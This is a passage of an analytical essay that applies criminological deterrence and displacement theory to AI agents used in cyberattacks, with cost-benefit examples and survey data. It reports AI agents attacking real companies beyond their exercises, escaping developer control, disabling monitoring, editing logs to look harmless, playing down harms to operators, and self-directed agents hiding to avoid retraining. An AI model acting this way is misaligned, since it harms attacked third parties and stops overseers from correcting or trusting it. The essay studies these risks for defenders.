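Such a curve, if it exists, would have the same starting point for every instance of a model, because they all start with the same general knowledge. Each burglar's curve starts from his own home, so a house that is remote for one burglar is next door to another. An undocumented system would be unfamiliar to every instance, which may give it some protection against a whole population of AI attackers that no house has against burglars. That protection could disappear quickly once one instance has explored the system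 and recorded what it found.

### Local knowledge that instances can share

Suppose the model's general knowledge raises the criminal's chance of success at a single office from 0.3 to 0.35. His expected gain rises to 0.35 × $1,000 = $350. His costs are still $357, so he gives up, but he is now only $7 short. The largest cost his software could still reduce is the $150 for learning how this office works. It could do so because this knowledge is particular to the office, and an instance that has gathered it can write it down for others.

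This already helps within one attack. When ARTEMIS found something promising, its supervisor immediately started another agent to investigate, and up to eight could work at once. One of the professionals noted a vulnerable server that others later reported, but never went back to it. Teams of agents can also do things that a single agent can't yet do. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes early experiments in which one GPT-4 agent exploited 87 percent of a set of publicly known flaws. In a follow-up, teams of agents that passed messages to each other exploited flaws that nobody had published.

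Notes can also outlast the instance that wrote them, as they did on the message board that OpenAI's agents used. When the police arrest a burglar, they also remove his knowledge of the estate, and going by Bernasco's figures, a newcomer would need years to get to know it as well. A new instance can learn what an earlier one recorded about a network in the time it takes to read a file. Removing one intruder may therefore do little to make the network unfamiliar to the next.

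Sharing works only if the agents keep good notes, and many don't. *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot* (Markovic, 2026) describes a review of 111 studies which found that agents lose track of passwords, open connections and network routes between stages of an attack, so they fail to use local knowledge they have already gathered. Shared notes can also spread errors. If ARTEMIS had recorded its imaginary login as a fact, every agent that relied on the note would have wasted time on it.

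Notes also go out of date when the target changes. In the simulated networks of *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), every successful move from one machine to another depended on login credentials, which no model can know from training. A company that replaces all its credentials after an intrusion makes that part of the notes useless to every instance at once. The company would have to change much more to make its network layout unfamiliar again.

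## Skill: switching to another kind of attack

The criminal would spend part of the $150 for learning about an office on learning a different kind of crime. He has spent years burgling houses, and offices have reception desks, cleaners, alarm contracts and little that he can sell in a pub. Cornish and Clarke developed the idea of choice-structuring properties partly to explain why some switches between crimes are much harder than others. A blocked offender looks for a crime that takes similar skill, tools, contacts and nerve, so offenders blocked from one crime should move to a few others at most.

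For example, someone who robs people at cash machines waits for a customer to withdraw money, threatens that person for a few seconds and leaves with the cash. Robbing a bank also yields cash, but he would have to control a room full of people in front of cameras, and he would probably need a partner and a driver. New York and Los Angeles tightened security at cash machines in the early 1990s. Crime at the machines fell, and the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing reports no evidence that it moved to banks or to other kinds of robbery. It is more surprising that robbers apparently didn't turn to mugging people in the street, which takes much the same skill and nerve. But a mugger usually can't tell who is carrying cash, whereas someone leaving a cash machine almost certainly is.

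Most offenders learn their skills from friends and accomplices, and from the crimes they commit. According to the same guide, highly motivated offenders may make the effort to learn a new type of crime, but opportunists, who are more common, probably won't. Skills can also disappear. Barnes imagines young criminals who would like to burgle a bank but rob convenience stores instead, because bank security improved years ago and they don't know anyone who has ever tried to burgle one.

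### Whether offenders specialise

All this assumes that offenders specialize in one kind of crime. The criminologists Michael Gottfredson and Travis Hirschi, who traced all kinds of crime to low self-control, rejected that assumption, writing in 1990 that "the evidence of offender versatility is overwhelming." Most criminal records do mix violence, theft, drugs and traffic offences. Barnes notes that if offenders are mobile generalists, displacement starts to look unstoppable.

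In *The Past Is Prologue*, DeLisi, Bunga and colleagues (2019) found both versatility and specialisation among serious young offenders in the custody of the California Youth Authority. A previous burglary raised the odds of a current burglary by 148 percent. The increase was 294 percent for robbery and 736 percent for selling drugs, which makes sense if a dealer needs suppliers and customers. DeLisi and colleagues argue that the same person can show both patterns. Someone with 40 arrests for ten types of crime is versatile, but he also specialises if 20 of those arrests are for the same crime.

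How specialised offenders appear also depends on the period studied. Sullivan, McGloin and colleagues (2006), in *Rethinking the "Norm" of Offender Generality*, found significant specialisation among male prisoners over short periods. McGloin, Sullivan and Piquero (2009), in *Aggregating to Versatility?*, found modest support for the idea that offenders prefer certain crimes for a while and then move on, so that their records eventually look varied. The short period matters more for displacement. A man who burgles houses one spring and sells drugs the next winter has a varied record, but if a new lock stops him in the spring, he may not have any drugs to sell or know anyone who would buy them.

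Versatility is also weaker evidence of skill than it seems, because many of the crimes on a mixed record require little skill. Someone who has shoplifted, fought and driven without a licence may not be able to forge a cheque. He might commit only easy crimes, and none when no easy one is available. The case for a skill limit therefore still holds despite Gottfredson and Hirschi's objection, at least for crimes that are hard to learn.

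Hacking seems to be one of those crimes, but more than half of the 37 criminal networks in *Cybercrime on the menu* also committed various crimes offline. The rest committed only certain forms of cybercrime. However, a network can recruit a hacker without any of its existing members learning to hack.

### How many trades one model has

A single AI model has some skill in far more fields than any burglar. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and compared the users' activity with the techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of cyberattack methods. The users had sought Claude's help with 482 techniques across all 14 of the catalogue's broad categories, from scouting a target to damaging it. The median user tried 16 techniques. Five years earlier, that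 number might have indicated a well-funded, experienced operation.

Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the least skilled users averaged about 16 techniques and the most skilled about 20. If a lack of skill still confined people to a few methods, the gap should be much wider. But these figures count the techniques people used the model for and don't measure how often the attacks worked.

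Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) describes a ransomware attack, JadePuffer, in which one hacker used AI agents for most of the work, including writing exploit code, stealing data and negotiating with the victim. Few people are good at both programming and extortion, so a gang would normally give those jobs to different members. The agent in AISI's tests that invented people to pressure a software maintainer switched from programming to persuasion just as easily, but its attempt failed.

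About 67 percent of the banned users used Claude to write malicious software, but only 6.5 percent used it for lateral movement (getting from one machine to others inside a network). Attacks on cloud systems were also fairly rare. It is hard to say how much of this difference reflects the model's abilities. Claude may have been worse at those tasks or refused them more often, or few of the users may have got far enough into a network to need them.

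Lin and colleagues' comparison on the university network is better evidence of uneven ability. Their agent beat all ten professionals on the old server but did worse than most of them on the remote-control tool. People who can do hard things with computers can usually do the easier ones, so we could guess that a human hacker who succeeded with the server would also manage the tool, but we can't safely assume this of an AI agent.

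Choice-structuring properties still apply to an AI attacker, but they group crimes differently than they do for a human offender. An agent that works through text commands may find a database and an old web server about equally convenient, and a program with buttons and menus much less so. Crimes that require a body, whether its own or a hired person's, are less convenient still. To predict where a blocked agent will go next, a defender should therefore look at what the agent can operate rather than which crimes a human offender would consider similar.

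### Knowing a method and carrying it out

An attacker may know every step of a method and still fail to complete it. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, tested how much AI helps people learn the steps of an attack and complete them. They gave 157 people three simulated attacks to carry out from start to finish, and a random half could use AI. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical experience. Almost everyone failed the harder attacks, with or without AI, and most of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

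AI helped novices most with the first questions in each attack. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding", because it seems to have given people some basic skills, the motivation to continue, or both. A burglar who wanted to try computer crime would need that help, but if the trial is a good guide, he would then get stuck at a later stage. Safeguards also hindered participants. Half of the participants with AI had at least one request refused, and 40 percent of those needed three or more follow-ups.

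The trial ended in January 2026 and used models from 2025, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. It also measured what people could do with an AI assistant, whereas an AI attacker carries out the steps itself. Later models completed AISI's Zero Energy network without human help, so the trial's results probably apply more to novices with chatbots than to the agents now available.

Small differences in reliability at each step greatly change how often a long attack succeeds. Suppose an agent must get all 32 steps of an attack right, the number in AISI's simulation of a company network. If it succeeds at each step 95 percent of the time, it completes the whole attack in 0.95³² = 19 percent of attempts. At 99 percent per step, it completes 72 percent. On the same assumptions, a rise from about 96 to 98 percent per step would be enough to produce the improvement between two versions of Claude Mythos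 Preview, from three successes in ten attempts to six in ten. Real agents can repeat a failed step, so this calculation underestimates how often they succeed, but it helps explain how a model can go from mostly failing to mostly succeeding without learning any new method.

Guru and colleagues found something similar among the banned accounts. The most dangerous user, who ran a state-sponsored espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in November 2025, used 30 techniques. Several users whom Anthropic rated as low risk had tried more. The campaign stood out because the attackers had built software around Claude that let the agent carry out one stage after another and decide what to do next. Building such software takes skill too, but the software is easier to pass on than a safecracker's skill, because whoever built it can give or sell it to people who couldn't have built it.

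### Copies that fail together

Human offenders differ, so a lock that defeats one burglar may not defeat another, whereas instances of one model have the same strengths and gaps. In AISI's Zero Energy test, each model either failed every run or succeeded in every run it finished. A dozen human hackers would be unlikely to get such uniform results. A model's runs do differ when a task is near the limit of its ability, because each run explores slightly differently. Mythos Preview, for example, succeeded in three of ten attempts at such a task.

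A defence could be much more valuable if all instances of a model lack the same skills. Suppose a company's unusual login system stops 60 percent of attackers. If ten human attackers try it independently, the chance that at least one gets in is 1 − 0.6¹⁰, or more than 99 percent. If ten instances of one model try it, and whatever stops one stops them all, the chance is only 40 percent, assuming the model is as likely as any human attacker to have the right skill. Starting more instances would not raise that chance.

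The operator can respond by using more than one model. If two models each fail in 60 percent of cases, independently of each other, both fail in 36 percent (0.6 × 0.6), so adding the second raises the chance of getting in from 40 to 64 percent. But if they were trained on much the same manuals and programs, they may fail on the same systems. If both fail in 55 percent of cases, the second model raises the chance to only 45 percent. To measure this overlap properly, researchers would need to count how often models from different developers fail on the same targets, using only targets that somebody is known to have broken into. The 198 ExploitGym tasks that no OpenAI model had solved are poor evidence of a shared blind spot, since many of the test's programs may be impossible to break into in the required way.

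Mixing models is getting easier. Axios reports that models anyone can download are approaching the hacking abilities of the leading companies' models, and that underground markets sell custom models and models with their safeguards removed. This should help most when a model refuses a task. In Lin and colleagues' study, for example, an operator could have replaced the two agents that refused.

People who use the same tools can share a blind spot, just as copies of a model do. The ten professionals in that study all failed on the old server because of their browsers. But people can borrow a different tool, while a gap in a model's abilities may last until its developer releases a better model. Every instance of the new model then has the missing ability, so a company that relied on the gap could suddenly lose its protection.

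### What offenders have done with AI

If AI makes it easy to switch to another kind of crime, unskilled offenders should be taking up harder ones. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) looked for this in the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's collection of posts from criminal forums. They analysed 97,895 threads from November 2022 to December 2025 that mentioned AI, and read about 3,200 of them closely. They found that AI mainly saved time for people who could already program. Novices got little from it and usually did better with ready-made scripts. One user explained that someone who doesn't know how code works can't tell which part has broken, and will struggle even to ask the AI to fix it.

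Most of the criminal use was in schemes that already needed little technical skill. Forum members used AI to fill websites with articles that earn advertising money, to produce cheap e-books, and to write to romance scam victims. Some romance scammers complained that chatbots were taking their victims. Many users were excited about "dark AI", chatbots that sellers advertised as having no safeguards, but hardly anyone reported succeeding with them. By late 2024, users found that a method for getting round a mainstream model's safeguards usually worked for only a few days or a week.

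Hughes and colleagues doubt that a lack of technical skill held most of these people back. Offenders can already buy or copy the programs they need, and running a criminal business depends more on administration, customer service and getting the money out. Newcomers also join forums for company and a sense of belonging, which they don't want from a chatbot. If this is right, easier access to technical skill would remove an obstacle that many online offenders already get around.

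Anyone can join the forums, so they provide little evidence about organised gangs, and a member with a profitable new method has good reason to keep quiet about it. Hughes and colleagues reply that if AI were transforming cybercrime, people would be selling tools and services based on it. Signs of such a market appeared soon after their data end. Sophos' *AI in the underground* reports that since the start of January 2026, more forum members have been offering to hire or work with specialists who can use AI for them. These offenders were still paying someone else for a skill they lacked. In June, Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) reported that criminals used AI mostly to speed up routine work and had not adopted fully autonomous systems as expected. Both companies sell security products, which gives them a reason to exaggerate the threat, so Rapid7's cautious finding deserves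 some weight.

The findings of Guru and colleagues are less reassuring. They rated 33 percent of the banned users as medium risk or higher in the first half of the year they studied, and 56 percent in the second half. More users with low or moderate skill were asking for help with work inside networks they had already entered, which used to require experience. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that Anthropic may have become better at detecting such users, and the data cover only the accounts it caught.

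The two studies cover different tools and periods, which helps reconcile their findings. The forum members were mostly talking about chatbots and coding assistants, while 80 percent of the banned users had used Claude Code, a tool that lets the model act on a computer. The second half of Anthropic's year also extends three months beyond the forum data. It seems likely that AI did little for unskilled offenders until late 2025 and has begun to do more since. But neither study followed individual offenders, so neither can show that anyone switched from one kind of crime to another. The Cambridge collection goes back more than 15 years, so researchers could perhaps follow forum members from before a police takedown to well after it and see whether those who use AI are more likely to switch.

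### The office break-in with cheaper learning

With an AI agent, the criminal's cost of learning about the office could fall from $150 to $5, the price of the computing an instance needs to explore the office's network. His total cost would then be $2 + $5 + $5 + $200 = $212. His expected gain is still $350, so he switches.

No single change would have been enough. The table starts with the original burglar and shows the effects of reducing the effort required, raising his chance of success from 0.3 to 0.35, and making learning easier, separately and together.

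| What changes | Expected gain | Costs | Does he switch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $300 | $470 | No |
| Effort | $300 | $357 | No |
| Chance of success | $350 | $470 | No |
| Learning | $300 | $325 | No |
| Effort and chance of success | $350 | $357 | No |
| Learning and chance of success | $350 | $325 | Yes |
| Effort and learning | $300 | $212 | Yes |
| All three | $350 | $212 | Yes |

In this example, the criminal switches only if learning becomes easier and at least one other thing also changes. The figures are invented, and with a richer office or a more cautious criminal, a different change might be decisive. But a defender who looked at each change separately would wrongly conclude that the criminal would still give up.

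The agent doesn't have to be very reliable either. The attack costs the criminal $212, of which only $12 is for the attack itself and $200 is the expected punishment. At that cost, the attack is worth trying if its chance of success is above about 21 percent, so an agent that fails three times out of four is good enough.

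## Fear of punishment and the cost of being detected

If the criminal stopped fearing arrest, the office break-in would cost him $12 instead of $212. If he feared arrest twice as much, the break-in would cost him $412, more than the $350 he expects to gain, so he would not attempt it.

### What deters people

In the switching condition, doubling the chance of detection has the same effect as doubling the punishment. People don't seem to respond that way. According to *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary by the US National Institute of Justice, the criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed the research in 2013 and concluded that the certainty of being caught deters people far more than the punishment does. In *Deterrence*, Nagin later refined this to the certainty of apprehension, since whether the police make an arrest matters more than what happens after it. In a 2024 paper for the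 research company NSI, Tyler ranks the speed of punishment below certainty and above severity.

Offenders are deterred by the risk they perceive. British police ran advertisements warning people who were looking for attack services. The police caught nobody this way, but attacks on British targets stopped growing while the advertisements ran.

Fear can also change how people offend without stopping them. Criminologists call this restrictive deterrence, an idea for which Lemieux and Abouzeid cite Jack Gibbs (1975) and Bruce Jacobs (1996). Jacobs studied crack dealers who had learned to recognise undercover police officers. Similarly, the women in Jersey City began working late at night, when they thought the police had gone home. If arrests fall after a crackdown, offenders may have stopped, or they may have become harder to catch.

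### What the fear of arrest consists of

A burglar who fears arrest dislikes prison itself, would lose the money and freedom he could otherwise have had, and may dislike risking so much even when the odds favour him. These usually go together in people, but an AI attacker could have one without the others.

Dislike of punishment has no evident counterpart in an AI system. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, a 2026 experiment, offers a small piece of evidence. Language models played a game in which players decide how many tokens to contribute, with or without a stage in which they can punish each other. When people played it, the option to punish raised contributions in the final round by about 12 tokens. The models' contributions fell by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens, depending on the size of the model. The punishment a model received in one round was also almost unrelated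 to how much it punished others in the next. However, players who failed to think ahead would behave in much the same way even if they minded losing tokens.

The loss of future opportunities matters to any attacker whose goal requires continued access. An agent that has to watch a company's email for six months has a strong reason to stay hidden, while an agent that needs one file has very little reason once it has the file. An agent can have this reason without any feelings about punishment. For example, the agents that warned each other about forced restarts could not finish their tasks if their runs ended.

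The loss from being detected depends on who bears it. If a defender shuts down one of an operator's 50 AI instances, the operator loses 2% of his workforce and can replace it within minutes, whereas an imprisoned burglar can't replace himself with a copy.

### Risk attitudes in language models

An AI's dislike of risk itself depends on its training. A risk-averse person might, for example, prefer a certain $40 to a coin flip for $100, which is worth $50 on average. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) measured such preferences in language models by making them choose between lotteries, and found that researchers could steer them. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) separates how risky a model believes a situation to be from how it acts on that belief. This distinction is useful for deterrence because a warning can correct an agent that has underestimated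 the risk, but may not affect one that knows the risk and accepts it.

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) includes a task that is more relevant to breaking into a network than choosing between lotteries is. An agent in a security exercise chooses between a safe step with a modest payoff and a riskier chain of steps that is worth more on average but can trigger detection.

The philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill have proposed making AI agents risk-averse on purpose. If an agent had aims that its developers never intended, they could then offer it a modest, reliable payment to cooperate, and it would prefer this to a small chance of gaining far more by rebelling. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tried to train models to have this preference. They used a standard formula for the value, or utility, that an agent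 places on an amount of money x:

**u(x) = −e^(−αx)**

The larger α is, the more the agent dislikes risk. Dhoot and colleagues set it at 0.01 per dollar. At that value, a coin flip that pays $100 or nothing has an average utility of −(0.5e⁻¹ + 0.5) = −0.684, the same as a certain payment of −100 × ln(0.684) = $38.

Such an agent would refuse the office break-in. It would value the criminal's 35 percent chance of $1,000 at only $43, and would treat a 5 percent chance of losing $4,000 as being as bad as a certain loss of about $3,700. It would also respond to severity more than to certainty, the reverse of what Nagin found in people. A 20 percent chance of losing $1,000 has the same average loss, $200, but the agent would treat it as only as bad as a certain loss of $839. The rarer, more severe punishment would therefore deter it more than four times as strongly.

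Dhoot and colleagues wrote descriptions of a risk-averse character and trained four models to behave as if they always had the description in front of them. They compared these models with versions trained directly on examples of the right choices. For two of the models, when the test format changed, the best character-trained versions made the intended choice in 90 and 95 percent of cases, compared with 46 to 57 percent for the versions trained on examples. For the other two, training on examples worked at least as well. One character-trained model became too cautious and, near the threshold, rejected every gamble it should have accepted.

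All four models also came to favour immediate rewards more strongly. This could undermine part of the training's purpose, because an agent that cares less about the future would be less deterred by the threat of losing access. The tests mostly concerned money and other resources, whereas a task-driven agent may care only about finishing its task. A criminal can also choose a model without this training. Trained risk aversion therefore seems more promising against self-directed agents, the kind Thornley and MacAskill worry about, than against human-operated ones.

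### Punishing the people responsible

A person who operates an AI agent can still go to prison. If the police can reach him, the agent changes his chance of being caught but not the punishment he faces if caught. If he lives in a country that will not prosecute him, he already had little to fear before he used AI.

A task-driven agent has no criminal operator, so punishment has to fall on whoever developed or deployed it. In TechRadar's *When the attacker has no human left to catch*, Richard Werner of the security company Trend Micro argues that an organisation that loosens an agent's safeguards and fails to contain it is accountable for both. American states have begun to act on a similar view. In early August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and colleagues in other states wrote to OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack, and Alabama announced a subpoena later that month.

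*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that California filed the lawsuit on 16 November. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without necessary safeguards and misled the public about safety. He wants a court to declare the company a public nuisance, order it to change its practices and make it give up any profits from them. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

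Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state is also asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. The complaint alleges that the company has told investigators about more than 80 cases of agents escaping its control in tests. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500), which would hardly deter a large AI company. The court could count violations differently, and the order and the loss of profits could cost far more.

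If certainty matters most for companies too, the number of incidents that regulators discover may be more important than the fine. The complaint alleges that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of its incidents. Lawsuits could encourage developers to prevent such incidents, but they could also lead to a corporate form of restrictive deterrence, in which developers look less hard for incidents or describe them more vaguely.

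Nerantzi and Sartor (2024), in *‘Hard AI Crime’*, propose deterring AI agents themselves from crimes that no person intended or could reasonably have foreseen. Their example is a trading agent that aims to make a profit and works out for itself that manipulating the market is the best way to do so. The agent cannot deserve blame, but it compares expected outcomes before acting, so a sanction included in that comparison counts against the crime.

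In Nerantzi and Sartor's example, manipulation earns the agent 10 units if it goes undetected and 8 if it is detected, because detection damages the agent's reputation. Honest trading earns 2. With a 0.2 chance of detection, manipulation earns 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 10 = 9.6 on average, so the agent manipulates. Nerantzi and Sartor argue that the sanction for a crime has to be greater than the gain. In this example, it would have to be almost four times the gain from undetected manipulation, because a sanction of S reduces the average by only 0.2 × S, and honest trading becomes the better choice only when S is above 38.

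They also explain why the sanction shouldn't be unlimited. The authorities might blame an innocent agent by mistake, and some acts that would normally be crimes are justified in an emergency. An agent without moral judgement can recognise such an emergency only roughly, by finding that the benefit of acting outweighs even a heavy sanction.

This treats every sanction as a price, which can backfire with people. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) cites a well-known study of daycare centres that began to fine parents for collecting their children late. More parents then came late, because they felt they could pay for lateness instead of feeling guilty about it. Nerantzi and Sartor's agent would never have felt that guilt, so a fine could not remove it.

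The main difficulty is that somebody has to build the sanction into the agent. A criminal would leave it out, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had no simple profit formula to which OpenAI could have added a fine. A project at the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law, which develops the idea further, proposes punishing only people, for failing to build such a mechanism into their agents or for delegating to them carelessly.

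### Rules without a penalty

An agent may also obey a rule that carries no penalty. To find out why its models had attacked real companies, Anthropic replayed parts of the incidents and changed what the models could see. The results below are for Claude Opus 4.7, which had mistaken a real company for the fictional target of its exercise.

| What Anthropic added | Only read pages or data | Went further | Total |
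|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48% | 21% | 69% |
| A record showing that the company was real and years old | 50% | 17% | 67% |
| A banner on the company's system saying that access was not permitted | 21% | 2% | 23% |
| A forceful note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

"Went further" includes changing data, trying to get round a login and scanning the system for weaknesses. The model already believed the company was real, so more evidence of that made little difference. It had also assumed it was allowed to attack, and the banner and the note corrected this without threatening any punishment. Under the economic theory of deterrence, behaviour should depend on the size and likelihood of the penalty rather than the wording of a rule, but Opus 4.7 responded to wording alone.

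A company could put up such a banner at almost no cost. It might help against a task-driven agent that has strayed, but a criminal can tell his agent to ignore banners, or tell the agent that the owner has given permission.

Claude Mythos 5, the model that published a malicious package, was harder to stop. At one point in the replay, evidence that the internet was real raised the share of runs in which the model said it was real from about 11 to 88 percent, but the model went ahead about as often as before. When Anthropic added a line stating that the server was live on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, but in 22 percent of those runs it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

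A reminder of which systems the task covered stopped Mythos 5 in 90 percent of replays when it came immediately before the model's next step, but in only 40 percent when the model had taken three more steps since the reminder. A burglar doesn't forget during a break-in that burglary is illegal, but a rule that restrains an AI agent at the start of a long run may be much less effective hours later.

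Anthropic also asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might be harming anyone. It admitted possible harm in 13 percent of its answers, and in 27 percent when Anthropic described the question as a private note the operators wouldn't read. Anthropic regards the effect as small but thinks it suggests the model plays down such concerns when talking to people. The model may have been responding to the chance of being stopped, or it may have learned to sound confident when it reports to someone. Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence in its four incidents, though the same model edited its history to look harmless in AISI's tests.

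Giving an AI attacker an easier way to stop can work as well as deterring it from continuing. Anthropic replayed the incident in which its internal research model's original target had shut down, this time telling the model that it could end an impossible task without penalty if it gave a valid reason. In every replay, the model gave up within four steps of discovering that the target was gone. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task eight times, but a configuration error kept it running, and it went on to attack a third party. The switching condition sets the value of giving up at zero, but for these agents a developer can raise that value by providing a working exit.

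### Agents that become harder to watch

Developers penalise models for misconduct during training, and this can produce something like restrictive deterrence. In experiments that Lemieux and Abouzeid discuss, researchers penalised models for the content of their visible reasoning, which then became harder to monitor. The comparison with crack dealers is loose, since a dealer changes his habits because he expects the police, while training reinforces whatever behaviour escapes the penalty, even if the model never expected one. In both cases, observers see fewer signs of misconduct without knowing whether there is less of it.

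Monitors can fail without any such training. Anthropic tested whether monitors that read a model's reasoning would have caught the company's incidents. They would have missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's repeated statements that everything was a simulation convinced them too. Other monitors, which can block an agent's actions as it works, caught this behaviour reliably. According to California's complaint, as Boone describes it, OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

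### Speed instead of stealth

Criminals who automate intrusions currently give up stealth for speed. Google and the NCSC both described the tools as noisy and fairly easy to detect, but the credential theft that Google reported in September took less than six hours. An attacker who finishes before anyone responds has much less reason to avoid detection.

Suppose the criminal now works from a country where the police will not pursue him. His noisy software raises the chance of detection from 0.05 to 0.3, but detection costs him only an account he can replace for $200. His expected loss from detection is 0.3 × $200 = $60. With the $12 for the attack itself, his total expected cost is $72, against an expected gain of $350. That total is two thirds lower than before, even though detection is six times as likely.

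Even if every detection came early enough to stop the theft, his expected gain would be 0.7 × 350 = $245, so he would still go ahead. An agent with the risk aversion that Dhoot and colleagues aimed for would not go ahead, because it would value the prize at $43 and treat the risk to the account as a certain loss of $107.

Detection costs more if it also exposes the method. A defender who works out how the agent got in can warn others, and the software's maker can repair the flaw. If the method is worth V dollars to the criminal, his total cost is 12 + 0.3 × (200 + V). If V is above about $927, this cost exceeds $350 and he holds back.

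A method that opens only offices like this one can't be worth more than about $927, the value at which holding back starts to make sense. Each break-in makes him 350 − 72 = $278 on average, and with a 0.3 chance of exposure each time, the method lasts for an average of 1 ÷ 0.3, or about 3.3, break-ins. Even with an endless supply of such offices, it would earn him 278 ÷ 0.3, or about $927. He therefore has no reason to spare one small office in order to rob the next. He would spare it only if the same method could also open something much richer, such as a bank.

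He could also become more careful. Suppose the method is worth $2,000, and working slowly costs another $100 in computing but brings the chance of detection back down to 0.05. A fast attack would cost him 12 + 0.3 × 2,200 = $672, so he would not make one. A slow attack would cost 112 + 0.05 × 2,200 = $222, so he would go ahead with it. The threat of losing the method would slow his attack on the office but not prevent it.

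A method can matter far more than the instance using it, because exposing the method can stop every instance that relies on it. A human operator bears that loss, so he has a reason to restrain his agents. A task-driven agent that cares only about its own run may have no such reason. At OpenAI, for example, after agents crashed Artifactory, the company closed routes that later agents could have used. Instances of a self-directed agent with shared aims would have more reason to protect a common method. They would have even more reason to protect the model itself, since a developer who discovered those aims could withdraw or retrain it. Such an agent might be the most afraid of detection and therefore the hardest to detect.

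How much an attacker loses by being detected also depends on what defenders do afterwards. Mass attackers can keep using an old exploit for years, as Allodi and colleagues found, if people don't update their computers. An attacker loses an account if a company detects the intrusion and tells nobody, but has to find a new method if the company reports the old one and other companies close the same gap.

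## Uncertainty about which targets are protected

A burglar who has just failed at one house usually can't tell whether the house next door has the same new lock. If he assumes it does and goes home, the neighbour is protected without having bought one. Clarke and Weisburd attribute diffusion of benefits to mistakes of this kind. When offenders overestimate a measure's reach, they fear arrest in places where the risk hasn't changed. Clarke and Weisburd call this deterrence. They use "discouragement" for cases where offenders decide that the remaining targets are no longer worth the effort, even if the risk seems the same.

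### How ignorance shelters unprotected targets

A bus company in the north of England put live cameras on two of its 80 double-deckers and dummy cameras on three others, and vandalism fell sharply across the whole fleet. The company had taken one of the camera buses round local schools, and the news had covered several young vandals identified by the cameras. Clarke and Weisburd report that the children knew what the cameras could do but not how many buses had one. A child who scribbled on ten buses chosen at random had a 78 percent chance (0.975¹⁰) of never meeting a live camera, so most of the fleet's protection probably came from children's false beliefs about how many buses had one.

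Telephone companies in New Jersey accidentally produced a similar effect when they began selling a device that displays a caller's number. Only 1 or 2 percent of customers had the device, but annoying calls fell by about 20 percent because callers could not know who had one.

The example of discouragement comes from a British housing estate where burglars often took the cash from coin-fed gas and electricity meters. A prevention project replaced the meters only in homes that had already been burgled, but burglaries fell across the whole estate. Burglars could no longer count on finding a meter in whichever house they picked. This too depended on burglars not knowing which homes still had meters, since a burglar with a list could have gone straight to them.

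Some of these cases have other explanations. At an English university, thefts and vandalism in the car parks fell from 138 to 65 in the year after video surveillance began. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing reports that they fell just as much in the one car park that the cameras did not cover. But security guards made six arrests in the first few months, and the people arrested may have been responsible for many of the earlier incidents. Clarke and Weisburd's cases also come from evaluations that were not designed to measure diffusion.

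### Finding the gap by trying

An offender can cure his ignorance by testing targets. Suppose that 95 percent of targets are protected, that the attacker can't tell which, and that the result of one test says nothing about the next. His chance of finding at least one gap in n tries is

**1 − 0.95ⁿ**

The chance of finding an unprotected office is 0.40 after ten tries and 0.99 after 100, and an attacker needs 20 tries on average. At the prices used earlier, the burglar spends $120 to find and try each office, or $2,400 for 20, which is far more than the $1,000 he hopes to steal. The criminal with an AI agent spends $7 per office, or $140 for 20. Protecting 95 percent of offices therefore also protects the other 5 percent from the burglar, but not from the criminal with the agent.

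The calculation fails if defenders notice the tests. Suppose each failed test has a 10 percent chance of shutting the attacker out of all the remaining targets. On each try, the attacker finds a gap with probability 0.05 and is shut out with probability 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095. The chance of ever finding a gap is then 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.095) = 34 percent, no matter how many targets there are or how little effort each test takes. This assumes that defenders share what they notice, since otherwise an attacker shut out by one company can try the next.

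Targets may also share defences, so that attempts on them are not independent. If 100 companies buy their security from ten suppliers, and each supplier's product either holds everywhere or fails everywhere, 100 attempts give the attacker ten independent chances, and the probability of finding a gap is 0.40 instead of 0.99. But a gap in one supplier's product lets the attacker into every company that uses it.

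Finally, the targets may not be interchangeable. A criminal who wants money can take it from any of the unprotected 5 percent, but a spy who wants one company's designs gains nothing if a different company is unprotected. Task-driven agents are often like the spy, because they need a particular file or answer. They can still try different ways of getting it. The agent that found the Australian health agency's file on a second server did this.

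An attacker can't detect some kinds of protection by testing a target. A burglar discovers a lock when he tries the door, but he can finish the burglary without noticing a hidden camera and learn about it only when the police arrive. An AI agent can rule out a locked door in seconds, but its speed doesn't help it find out whether someone is secretly recording what it does.

### Random protection

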